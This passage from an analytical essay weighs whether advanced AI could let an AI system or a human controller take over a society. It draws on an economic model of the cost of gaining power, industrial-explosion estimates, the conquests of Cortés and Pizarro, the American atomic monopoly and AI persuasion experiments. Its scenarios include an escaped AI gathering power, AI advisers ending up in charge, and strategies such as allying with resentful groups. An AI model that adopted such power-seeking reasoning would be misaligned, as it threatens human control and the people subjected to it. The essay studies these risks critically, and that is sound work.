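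$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y)$$

The AI keeps adding to its strength as long as each increase brings in more than it takes to acquire. If this holds at every level up to that of the strongest person, the AI ends up taking everything.

A made-up example shows how much the cost matters. Suppose people own 100 units of resources, spread evenly so that an AI with strength *y* can take 100*y* units, and reaching that strength costs 80*y*² units. The AI keeps the most by stopping at *y* = 0.625, where the marginal cost of strength, 160*y*, equals the marginal gain of 100. It takes 62.5 units, spends 31.25 of them on strength and keeps the other 31.25. Taking all 100 units would leave it with only 20. If strength cost half as much, 40*y*², each increase would bring in more than it cost, so the AI would take all 100 units and keep 60.

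On this view, an AI workforce might help a human controller gain power without making anything newly possible. If it halved the price of soldiers, spies and tax inspectors, someone who used to settle for partial control might find full control worth paying for.

Gans adds that because the AI starts with nothing, it must be able to gain the strength to rob the very weakest people without spending any resources. After that, each theft has to supply the resources needed for the next one. This first stage might be hard for an AI that had escaped its owners, but a billionaire or a head of state could skip it.

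The model leaves out two of the largest difficulties of acting. It assumes that using power takes no further resources once you have acquired it, and that weaker people can't band together. A ruler who seizes one province gives the others a reason to form an alliance, which makes each further province harder to take. That could stop him halfway, even if AI made the first one easy to take. But the model also leaves out people who surrender without a fight because they think resistance is hopeless, which makes power easier to gain.

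Gans uses the model to argue that an AI might choose not to seek power. He imagines an AI that wants to make paperclips and would benefit from more resources. He assumes that it can gain power only by building another AI that specialises in gathering power. The second AI would be stronger and keep everything it took, so the first has a good reason not to build it.

A human who wants to rule faces a version of the same choice, because an AI that is good enough at gathering power to be useful might keep that power for itself. But Gans assumes that the paperclip AI understands all the consequences of what it builds. Ambitious people often don't, so the risk might deter only the careful ones.

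### Slow adoption

Most of the economic power in Hadshar's account would come from AI doing work that people do now. AI can take over that work only as fast as firms adopt it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, as it did when factories switched from steam to electric motors. A firm that buys an AI system has to connect the system to its records, change how staff work and decide who is responsible when the system makes a mistake. Slow adoption might also slow AI's improvement, since it is hard to get good at most jobs without doing them.

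Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives evidence on both sides, though he thinks diffusion will matter much less than this objection implies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He wrote in August 2026 that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, and that people had adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. But he had tried and failed to automate his own job at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, and he thought watching Claude run a small shop was a bit like watching a child with a lemonade stand.

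The comparison with the personal computer is weaker evidence than it sounds. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email has adopted generative AI, but the chatbot hasn't taken over their job, and their employer may be no more profitable. The AI companies are also unusual, because they understand the technology better than anyone else and programmers can often check an AI's code by running it.

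Binder mainly argues that AI that can do a whole job will spread differently from tools that do part of one. A company has to reorganise itself to get much out of a new machine, but it already knows how to take on a new employee. He expects the transition to take a few years at most, which he thinks is trivial when nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This seems too quick for hospitals or courts, where the public may not accept a machine even if it does the job well, but it is plausible for warehouses and call centres.

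Slow adoption also hinders some routes to power much more than others. A company that wants to become rich enough to dominate politics needs thousands of other firms to buy its AI. A government that wants to watch its citizens, or an army that wants to replace its soldiers, only has to change its own organisation. Its leader can order the change, although officials who expect to lose their jobs will have reasons to delay it.

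### Ways round the limits

One answer to the objection is that some plans can be carried out entirely on computers. Luuk accepts that his argument is weakest there, and gives software flaws, financial systems and network intrusions as examples. A hacker can find out within seconds whether an attack has worked, so an AI could make a great many attempts in the time a chemist needs for one experiment. The AI would still have to find a flaw that leads to something important, get the access to exploit it and act before the defenders respond. Luuk points out that each of these steps depends on how the particular system works.

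An attacker also has to turn a digital success into other kinds of power before he can control society. A thief who steals a billion dollars can lose it if the bank reverses the transfer. If he keeps it, he still has to spend it on people or equipment, which brings back the costs of acting. Digital attacks are more useful for disabling things than for running them. Someone who shut down a country's power grid could do terrible damage or extort a ransom, but he would still be far from governing the country.

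A second answer is that AI doesn't need a body, because the world is already full of machines and people who follow instructions. Amodei's imagined AI could order materials, operate laboratory equipment and tell humans which experiments to run. Binder notes that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s and have since performed surgery with them. The arms have long been good enough, but they lacked a cheap and skilful operator. The weapons a would-be ruler needs may also exist already, in which case he has to get somebody to hand them over and doesn't need to run any experiments.

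The easiest way for a controller to get physical work done is to hire people, but he then depends again on people who might refuse. The technicians, lorry drivers and electricians carrying out his AI's plans could go on strike or call the police. He would have to hide the purpose of the work from them, as the organisers of the Manhattan Project did, or pay them enough not to ask about it.

### Robots that build robots

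The most ambitious answer is that machines could do this physical work too. In an "industrial explosion", robots would build factories that build more robots, so physical production would grow exponentially without human workers.

Binder estimates how fast it could go by using input-output tables, in which the American government records what each of 402 industries buys from all the others. The table for cars, say, shows how much steel, rubber and electricity goes into them. He adds robots and computer chips as inputs in place of human labour and then applies a method of John von Neumann's to find the fastest rate at which the whole economy could copy itself. His estimates are:

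| Situation | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Fully automated economy that reinvests everything | about 1 year |
| The same, allowing for construction delays | well under 2 years |
| The same as the first, but reinvesting only half its output | 20 months |
| Fully automated economy that gives up fossil fuels | closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Today's economy, starting to automate | several years for the first doubling |

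The American economy now takes decades to double its physical output. It consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and uses most of the rest to replace what wears out. Building extra factories would be pointless because nobody would be there to work in them. Once factories can produce their own workers, it makes sense to build as many as possible.

A humanoid robot contains roughly the same kinds of parts as a car, and Binder thinks mass production would bring its price down to tens of thousands of dollars. If a $30,000 robot works around the clock and replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. He also argues that a few jobs that only humans can do wouldn't stop growth. If one task in 20 still needed a person, the people who used to do the other 19 could switch to it, so output could grow about twentyfold before workers ran short.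 This assumes that people can move to the remaining jobs. Accountants can't quickly become electricians, though in Binder's scenario they would have AI to help them learn.

His estimates assume no new technology, so they are conservative in one respect. Some readers thought Forethought's analysis of the idea, *The industrial explosion*, was too cautious. In a LessWrong discussion of it, one commenter objected to using the speed at which living things multiply as an upper limit for machines. He argued that evolution had no reason to find the best possible design, so this was like assuming that no robot could ever be faster than a cheetah. He is right about that, but it doesn't show that engineers will find a better design soon. Living things can grow from materials around them, whereas a robot now needs chips from one of the most complicated factories in the world.

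Binder's estimate depends most on the assumption that AI can already do every kind of physical work well. He thinks that a system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering require it to understand how objects move. It might, but repairing a blast furnace is much harder than folding laundry, which today's robots can do. The tables, which show what industries would have to buy in an automated economy, can't establish whether the machines would work.

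If they did, an industrial explosion would answer much of the objection from materials and labour, but it wouldn't remove the risks of being noticed, at least at first. Binder expects robot production to go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, and electricity generation to take about four years to double. Nobody could hide this from satellites or copper suppliers. A company or country that tried to build overwhelming power this way would be visible to everyone with reason to stop it during the years when it was most vulnerable, although they might mistake the buildup for an ordinary investment boom.

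### Whether the limits deny the power or delay it

A few of these limits are absolute. No AI will be able to plan a revolution by predicting what each of a million people will do next year, or send a signal to the other side of the world without delay. But someone trying to rule through AI doesn't need either ability. The cost of acting seems more likely to stop them, because if enough people join forces against them, taking power may remain too difficult however long they wait. Slow experiments, missing data and slow adoption would mostly delay them.

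Construction delays slow a leader's rivals too, so whether they hurt the leader depends on what the rivals do in the meantime. Suppose a leader's AI takes one month to design a new weapon and a rival's takes ten, and both then need two years to build it. The leader would finish after 25 months and the rival after 34, so the leader would still be nine months ahead but no longer ten times as fast. The rival would also have two years, while the leader was building, to find out about the weapon, copy the design or bomb the factory.

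A full industrial explosion would make a lead more valuable again. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. If the economy doubled only once every 25 years, the same head start would mean about 6% more production. The physical limits therefore protect other people best before automated industry gets going, when a leader has clever plans but little capacity to carry them out. If those people do nothing during that period, the same limits will slow them down when they try to catch up.

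## What the historical comparisons show

No country has yet faced a rival with automated industry, so both sides of this debate use history to judge how much a technological lead matters. Writers who think a small group with better AI could take over a society often cite the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Sceptics tend to cite the atomic bomb, which the United States alone possessed for four years, or the electric motor, which took decades to change how factories worked.

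### Three conquests

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues that a small force with a modest advantage can sometimes take over a large society. Kokotajlo, who forecasts the progress of AI, relies on three campaigns from the early 1500s:

| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where and when | Mexico, 1519–1521 | Peru, from 1532 | Indian Ocean, 1506–1513 |
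| European soldiers | about 500 at first, 1,000 at the end | 168 at first | usually about 1,000 |
| Opponent | Aztec empire, several million people | Inca empire, which was much bigger | port cities and the empires around them |
| Epidemic | began during the war | began before he arrived | none |
| What he took | the whole empire | the whole empire | strategic ports |

Hernán Cortés destroyed his ships so that his men couldn't retreat, then marched inland. He fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. By his own account, he took the emperor Moctezuma hostage soon after reaching the capital, Tenochtitlan, and ruled through him. In 1520 he left the city to fight a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him because his expedition was illegal. He defeated it and recruited the survivors, but the Aztecs then drove him out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses.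 He found shelter in Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, gathered an enormous army of allies and captured the capital in 1521.

Francisco Pizarro reached Peru just after one claimant to the Inca throne had defeated his brother in a civil war. Pizarro invited the winner to a meeting, ambushed him and gave orders through him for months before killing him. The Spanish then ruled through puppet emperors. One, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake the capital. The Spanish needed about 40 years to gain complete control.

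Afonso planned to seize the ports that controlled trade between Asia and Europe. Kokotajlo overstates Afonso's success by saying he had carried out this plan by 1513, because his attack on Aden failed that year and other merchants could still use the Red Sea. But Afonso did take Goa and Malacca, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo doesn't think better weapons are enough to explain all this. He asks us to imagine that Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home. They would have known the country far better than he did, but Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered it. He thinks the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, mainly because they had practice. The Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa, and Pizarro interviewed Cortés before he set out, while the Incas had never heard what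 happened to the Aztecs.

In the short talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey. The conqueror does this by beating rivals one at a time and by becoming a better "Schelling point" than they are, meaning a choice people settle on because they expect everyone else to. This is close to Singh's account of coups. Each victory brings allies who can fight in the next battle, so a conqueror never has to be stronger than everyone else combined.

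A participant in the discussion after the talk added that the size of a conquest might then depend less on the size of the advantage than on how many people there are to conquer. A made-up example shows why. Suppose an army starts with 500 soldiers and every battle leaves it 50% larger, because the new allies outnumber the dead. After 15 battles it has

$$500 \times 1.5^{15} \approx 219{,}000$$

soldiers. If every battle leaves it 10% smaller instead, it has about 100. A fairly small difference in skill or equipment could decide which of these happens.

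Kokotajlo applies this to an AI that wants power for itself, but he also suggests a version in which some humans have AI advisers and others don't. In his telling, the humans with advisers win, and the advisers somehow end up in charge. The advisers could also keep obeying whoever controls them.

### Whether disease explains the conquests

Readers objected that Kokotajlo had left out disease. The people of the Americas had no immunity to smallpox or measles, and one reader, Matthew Barnett, thought these diseases were the main reason the Spanish won. Kokotajlo answered that no epidemic had helped Afonso, and that smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. Even if disease had reduced an empire's strength by 90%, he argued, a force that seemed to have beaten an opponent 10,000 times its size would still have beaten one 1,000 times its size.

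Barnett replied that a state losing 90% of its people loses more than 90% of its strength, because nobody knows who is in charge any more. He is surely right that strength doesn't fall in proportion to population. Kokotajlo thought the death toll at the time of the conquests was nearer 50%, and pointed out that adventurers didn't take over European kingdoms after the Black Death.

Kokotajlo had written his essay after reading only Wikipedia, so he then published predictions about what he would conclude from a proper history. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he gave an 80% chance that he would come to think Cortés had a better than one-in-ten chance of winning without disease. After reading the book, he concluded that the chance was above one in ten and might have been above one in two. His main reason was that Cortés had ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived.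 Kokotajlo had briefly added "in times of chaos & disruption" to his conclusion, but withdrew it after reading more.

The months of Spanish rule may never have happened. Camilla Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, finds the story hard to believe because Cortés had about 500 men and one translator in a city of a quarter of a million, and his men depended on their hosts for every meal. One of his captains recalled that nobody could go further than a musket shot from their quarters without permission. Cortés also had a legal motive to lie. The Spanish king could annex a country only if it submitted voluntarily or lost a just war, so it helped Cortés to say that Moctezuma had submitted first and his people had rebelled later. Townsend thinks Cortés seized Moctezuma only in April 1520, when the other Spanish army landed and he had nothing left to lose.

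For his test, Kokotajlo used William Prescott's history from the first half of the 19th century. Historians have since moved a long way from it. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* describes newer scholars who work from documents in indigenous languages and are wary of explanations based on technology and disease. This doesn't make Prescott wrong about everything, but his book wasn't a hard test of the idea that Cortés was a brilliant conqueror.

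Historians disagree about the role of disease. Matthew Restall puts it among five factors that together explain the outcome, according to SuperSummary's study guide to his book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. Townsend agrees with Kokotajlo that disease wasn't decisive, because it weakened both the Aztecs and the allies of the Spanish. But she thinks technology was decisive, and that the Spanish had a much larger lead in it than Kokotajlo suggests.

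### Allies, weapons and ships

Restall's best-known objection is that the Spaniards didn't conquer Mexico by themselves. According to a 2021 article published by Oxford University Press, the legend of 500 heroic Spaniards leaves out tens of thousands of Mesoamericans who served as guides, warriors and translators. Publishers Weekly's review of Restall's book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, describes the conquest as "in many respects a civil war between natives."

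Kokotajlo doesn't dispute this. He estimates that Cortés had 80,000 to 200,000 native allies at the final siege, or 80 to 200 for every Spaniard. The Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors, so the two armies may have been about equal. The ratio of 10,000 to 1 compares the Spaniards who landed with the whole population of the empire, so it doesn't describe the odds in any battle they won.

The Spaniards' rule over their own allies is more surprising than the fall of the Aztec empire. A large coalition of the empire's angry subjects and neighbours brought it down, but the few hundred foreigners in that coalition ended up ruling the rest. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for fighting and probably thought they were using the Spaniards. Afterwards, the Spanish treated them better than other native peoples, but broke treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

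Townsend's answer is that the allies saw that Spanish technology could help them or be used against them. Cortés burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages before the Tlaxcalans joined him. On open ground his men were nearly invincible, because horsemen with lances could break up a crowd and native arrows seldom got through metal armour. In the final campaign, the Spaniards fought for several weeks before one of them died of his wounds. They were more vulnerable on Tenochtitlan's narrow causeways, and lost at least 400 men when they fled the city.

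She considers ships the most important technology. Seven arrived with men and supplies in the middle of 1520, shortly after that disaster, and three more early in 1521. Some allies left after a Spanish defeat, and Cortés wrote that they came back just after he received news of another ship. Kokotajlo, by contrast, says the conquistadors more or less succeeded without support from home. That is true of the Spanish government, which sent no army, but Cortés could lose most of his men and replace them within a year because people in the Caribbean and Spain wanted to join him.

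Restall gives weapons a smaller role. He thinks that guns were often useless in the humid climate and that the steel sword was the most useful Spanish weapon. Kokotajlo points out that many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. After reading Prescott, he ranked horses above armour, swords and guns, and wondered whether the small warships built by Cortés's shipbuilder for the lake around Tenochtitlan had been necessary for victory.

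Historians also disagree about how much Cortés himself mattered. Restall calls him "a mediocre captain" who was incredibly lucky, according to HistoryNet. A reviewer of Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* thought he was trying too hard. In Mexico News Daily's *Historian’s book strives to better understand Mexico’s Spanish invaders*, Fernando Cervantes gives Cortés more credit, for noticing that the capital depended on imported food and deciding to starve it. Townsend thinks the conquest was harder than people imagine, but that another expedition would eventually have succeeded if Cortés had failed. If so, Mexico shows what a large gap between two societies can do, but it is little evidence of what one clever group could do with a small advantage.

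### Portugal in the Indian Ocean

Kokotajlo's argument therefore depends on the example of Afonso, who had no epidemic to help him and only a slight technical lead. The political scientist Jason Sharman thinks Europeans before the Industrial Revolution had even less of an advantage. In *Myths of military revolution*, he says the new armies and tactics European states developed at home were absent from their expeditions overseas. He thinks Europeans expanded because they found local allies and, above all, because they deferred to powerful states in Asia and Africa. According to StrategyPage's review of his book, they built large land empires only in the Americas, where disease was more decisive than military superiority. Elsewhere they mostly held small coastal settlements.

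Other historians give European methods more credit. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) describe the "military revolution" thesis, which holds that a military and naval advantage often made expansion possible and profitable. They say fortresses built for artillery helped Europeans everywhere keep what they had taken. But the Omanis took Mombasa from the Portuguese in 1698 despite its European-style fortifications (Asian Review of Books, *Empires of the Weak*).

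Kokotajlo sees no reason not to count the capture of ports, since Afonso was vastly outnumbered and Malacca was a city-state with a much bigger army than his. Afonso's victories support Kokotajlo's claim that you can't predict the winner by counting soldiers. But they don't show that a small force can take over a large society, because India's rulers still ruled India and the Portuguese were a minor power there. Afonso's case is the only one that avoids the objection about disease, but he gained less than the other conquerors.

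That leaves Kokotajlo without a clean example of a small force taking over a whole society with a modest advantage and no epidemic. He is still right on the narrower point that a conqueror doesn't need to be stronger than the rest of the world, since Cortés plainly wasn't.

### What the conquests suggest about AI

Someone who controlled a very capable AI could probably find allies as Cortés did, because every society contains groups who resent the people in charge. He would have something to offer them, and they might expect to get rid of him later. Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters in a conquest is when it becomes impossible to throw the invaders out, even if they take another century to gain full control. The Tlaxcalans didn't notice when that date passed. A political party that came to depend on one company's AI to run its campaigns and ministries might also fail to notice when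 it became too late to get rid of the company.

But the Incas had no warning, while governments in 2026 read about the dangers of AI every week. It is also unclear which side would have the advantage in experience. An AI can study every coup and conquest on record, but it has never carried one out, and its opponents would be in surroundings they know.

Cortés's example should also worry anyone who hopes to control advanced AI. The governor of Cuba organised the expedition, changed his mind about its commander, and then sent the army that failed to arrest Cortés. The governor got nothing from the conquest that made Cortés rich and famous.

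### One modern person in the stone age

Ngo has remarked that one modern person couldn't take over the stone-age world. The thought experiment is meant to show that knowledge is of little use without a society that can apply it. A modern visitor would know about gunpowder and germs but would have nobody to mine the sulphur and no way to make a microscope. She would also depend on others for food while she learned the language.

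Something like this happened in Mexico in 1511, a few years before Cortés arrived. A Spanish ship sank on its way from Panama, and some of the crew drifted to the coast of Yucatán. They came from the same society as the conquistadors and knew roughly the same things. The Maya killed some of them and enslaved others, and by 1519 only two were known to be alive. Gerónimo de Aguilar was a slave. Gonzalo Guerrero had married into a noble family and become a war leader, apparently because he understood how Spaniards fought, but he served a Maya lord and was not a ruler himself.

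The comparison between Guerrero and Cortés supports the critics who say that power depends on other people's support. It is a good argument against the scenario in which one AI outwits the world with a few clever ideas. Like Grace's argument about culture, it applies less well to a large AI workforce.

The modern person in the stone age also lacks the tools that other people made, whereas an AI system would already be surrounded by them. Guerrero lacked them too, and he might have done better in a town with a cannon foundry.

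### Industrial Britain

The outcome in Patel's example also differs between individuals and the groups they belong to. Richard Trevithick built high-pressure steam engines, and in 1804 one of his locomotives pulled ten tons of iron along nearly ten miles of track in Wales. He died poor in 1833. Meanwhile, Britain was becoming the strongest country in the world. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that its share of world manufacturing rose from about 2% in 1750 to 23% in 1880. By the early 1920s, the British Empire contained about a quarter of the world's people.

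This fits Patel's view that intelligence does more for groups than for the clever people in them. Britain benefited from having thousands of inventors and mechanics who improved each other's machines, even though many of them made no money.

It is less clear that they gave Britain its empire. Robert Clive of the East India Company won the Battle of Plassey in 1757, 14 years before Trevithick was born. Clive had about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, and faced roughly 50,000. He had secretly bribed one of the enemy's commanders, Mir Jafar, to keep his troops out of the fighting. Within eight years this private company had gained the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, one of the richest regions in Asia. This looks much more like Cortés's conquest than the work of a nation of inventors. Industry later made British power far greater, with steam gunboats that could travel up China's rivers.

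Wealth and power were also unevenly shared within Britain. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Much of the difference went to people who owned mills and mines. The Reform Act of 1832 gave seats in Parliament to industrial cities such as Manchester, but afterwards only about one man in five in England and Wales could vote, and no women could. So the country gained enormous power in the decades after Trevithick's locomotive, but most of its people had no say in how the government used it.

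Parliament later extended the vote to most working men, in 1867 and 1884, and trade unions forced employers to raise wages. The unions could do this because the mills couldn't run without their members. The automated firms that Patel expects would have no workers to go on strike, so Patel's comparison should worry people who don't own such firms, even though it is reassuring about lone geniuses.

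### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945, when it tested the first one, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. During that time, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and the Chinese Communists won most of their civil war against a government backed by the United States. Sceptics conclude that even a monopoly on an apparently decisive weapon doesn't bring control of the world.

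One reason is that the Americans had very few bombs. They had about nine in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948. None were ready to use, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. The air force had only about 30 bombers that could carry them. In May 1949, a committee of American officers estimated that dropping all 133 bombs in the air force's war plan on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but wouldn't make the Soviet Union surrender.

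A war would also have been very destructive, and the people America wanted to protect would have suffered first, because the Soviet army could probably have overrun western Europe. American voters had just been through a world war and wanted their sons home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. President Truman was reluctant to use the bomb again. Some people urged him to be bolder, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons. Russell argued that America should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy.

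The bomb was perhaps even less useful at home, where a president couldn't use it to change legislators' votes. While Truman was the only leader with atomic weapons, Congress overrode his veto of a major law on trade unions, and most journalists expected him to lose the 1948 election.

Believers in decisive advantage have good answers to some of this. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom grants that America didn't use its nuclear monopoly to form a world government, but he gives reasons why an AI might behave differently. People are usually unwilling to gamble everything for a chance of gaining much more, and they follow moral rules against attacking first. Officials also have to agree before a government can act. A machine with simple goals might have none of these constraints. A human controller would have some of them, depending on the person. Hitler or Stalin might have used a four-year monopoly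 more aggressively than Truman did.

The other important reason is that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. The American arsenal grew to about 170 bombs in 1949 and about 18,000 in 1960. Had the monopoly lasted until 1960, an American president could have threatened to destroy any country without fearing a nuclear reply. But the Soviet Union built its own bomb while the American arsenal was still small, partly because spies had given it the American design. Four years was too short a lead because turning the invention into a large arsenal took longer. Someone who controlled advanced AI might need far less time if it sped up their factories much more than their rivals'.

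AI also differs from the atomic bomb because it is useful for more than making threats. An AI workforce might audit a leader's opponents, run a ministry and design a better bomb, which makes it a more plausible means of controlling a society than any weapon. Its usefulness is also a reason to expect less of a monopoly, because companies make money by selling AI to the thousands of firms that want it, whereas atomic bombs had no commercial market.

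### Electrification

Critics who expect AI to spread slowly often compare it to electricity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. According to the economic historian Paul David, their share reached about half only around 1920, and the large gains in productivity came in the following decade.

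The delay came mostly from the need to reorganize factories around the motors. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the machines to the shafts. At first, many owners replaced the engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some coal. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then build on one floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work. But this layout required new buildings and new ways of managing staff, and few owners wanted to demolish a factory that still made money.

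Narayanan and Kapoor use this history to argue that AI will change the economy over decades. Binder's reply, that firms already know how to take on a new employee, applies here too. Unlike a motor, an AI could perhaps tell a factory's owner how to reorganise it. But some of the delay came from physically rebuilding factories, which an AI couldn't do.

Electrification also supports the view that a general technology disperses power, but only among the people who used electricity. Any manufacturer could buy a motor, and none could keep motors from the others. But by 1932, eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of America's privately owned electricity industry. Their owners had stacked companies on top of each other, so that a small investment at the top could control a vast business at the bottom. In 1935, Congress passed a law that broke up most of these groups, despite intense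 lobbying by the industry.

Although everybody used electricity, a handful of its suppliers became very powerful, but they lost to an elected government. They couldn't have governed without Congress or defended themselves against the police, and they would have lost their licences if they had cut off a city to punish its voters. AI companies are in much the same position for now. That could change if the government came to need their systems for its own work and had nowhere else to get them.

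### What a set of chosen cases can prove

Cortés took over an empire without being stronger than everyone else, which shows that it can be done. The United States once had a monopoly on atomic weapons and did not end up ruling the world, so a unique and terrible weapon does not always bring that much power. But neither example shows how often a technological lead brings control, and most of the disagreement about AI is over how likely that is.

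Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had cherry-picked his cases. He replied that three great conquests by people from one small region within about 30 years could hardly be a coincidence. He also says he hadn't heard of Afonso when he began writing. He predicted from the first two cases that there would be a third like them, then looked for one and found it. That gives his argument some support, but he was looking for successes, and someone looking for failures would have found those too.

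Asked about failures after his talk, he guessed that between six and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in 1520, led one of them. He landed in Florida in 1528 with several hundred men, and only four of them reached Mexico alive. Kokotajlo would say that Florida had no empire to conquer, but an empire can be easier to take over, because an invader can seize its capital and a ruler whom people are used to obeying. The Maya, who lived in many small states, resisted the Spanish for much longer.

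The failures elsewhere were larger. Portugal and the Habsburgs, who ruled Spain, spent huge amounts of money and lost many lives in North Africa, and achieved very little. Portugal gained almost no territory in Japan and only a trading post in China.

The three successes aren't independent of each other. Pizarro copied Cortés, and both had the same horses and swords and brought the same diseases, so their conquests are statistically closer to one case than to two.

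A fairer test would begin with a list of technological leads that someone had drawn up without looking at what happened next. It would record how large each lead was, how long it lasted, whether an individual, a firm or a government held it, and whether rivals could copy the technology. Only then would the researcher check who had gained control of what. Such a list would include some that nobody mentions in debates about AI:

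- The Byzantine navy had Greek fire, a burning liquid that saved Constantinople from Arab fleets. The government kept the recipe so secret that nobody knows it today, but the empire never recovered most of the land it had lost.
- China had a far larger ocean-going fleet than any European country in the early 1400s, and stopped its great voyages in 1433.
- At Omdurman in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns killed about 10,000 Sudanese soldiers and lost fewer than 50 of its own. Britain then dominated Sudan for more than half a century.

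Nobody appears to have carried out this test for control of whole societies. Its results would need careful reading. Suppose a researcher found 30 comparable leads, none of which had brought control. If the true rate were one in ten, the chance of such a result would be

$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$$

so we could be fairly confident that the rate was below one in ten. That would answer people who think control is the normal result of a large lead. It wouldn't reassure anyone who thinks a 5% chance of permanent tyranny is far too high.

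The people who held the leads on the list needed many others to row the ships, load the guns and collect the taxes, and several of them failed because those people died, deserted or refused to pay. A controller with an AI workforce might not have that limit, in which case the historical cases would understate his chances. But a controller today would also face governments that have their own AI and know about conquests like Cortés's, whereas many past conquerors faced opponents who had never seen their weapons and had no way to get them.

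## What AI systems have achieved so far when they act on people, networks and the physical world

Researchers can test today's AI systems repeatedly, whereas historians can't rerun the siege of Tenochtitlan with different weapons. Such tests can check predictions that Narayanan and Kapoor made in an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predicted that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at political forecasting or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

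They think people's main disadvantage against machines is speed. A chess program wins because it can calculate far more moves than a person, but they believe few real tasks reward calculation on that scale. They also admit that the predictions should allow for minor human weaknesses, such as losing patience with someone who won't be persuaded, though they aren't sure how much.

The blogger Scott Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, he agreed that some forecasting error is unavoidable but saw no reason why the limit should lie at the human level. He argued that an observer in 1980 might have taken professional pundits for the best possible forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and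 teams of them later did better still. Alexander conceded that forecasting is closer to its limit than most things are. On persuasion, he asked whether someone who had only ever seen their own village could have imagined a person as persuasive as Ronald Reagan.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that he had misread them. They don't think biology sets a fixed limit on what people can do. Better polls and better training improve human forecasts, and research that uses AI may improve them further. They claim that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit from enormous amounts of computation, so a trained team with simple tools can make forecasts nearly as good as the available information allows.

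Alexander's history does show that people tend to underestimate the ceiling. The reply to him also raises a difficulty, because the prediction can be tested only if the human team's tools really are simple. A team that could consult the best AI could always match it by copying its answers, so the prediction could never fail.

### Persuading people in conversation

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, which they describe in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems and supported the work.

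In the first three experiments, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political, and the researchers compared every persuader's effect with that group's results.

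The human opponents included strong persuaders. One group had come through a four-round persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Everyone except the random group could win up to £1,000.

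| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems shifted participants' views by about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans. After allowing for luck, the researchers found no individual human who was more persuasive than the AI.

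The coached debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but their one-point gain could have been due to chance.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. So the researchers made some of the AI systems write short messages and wait about a minute and a half before sending them. These systems' lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points.

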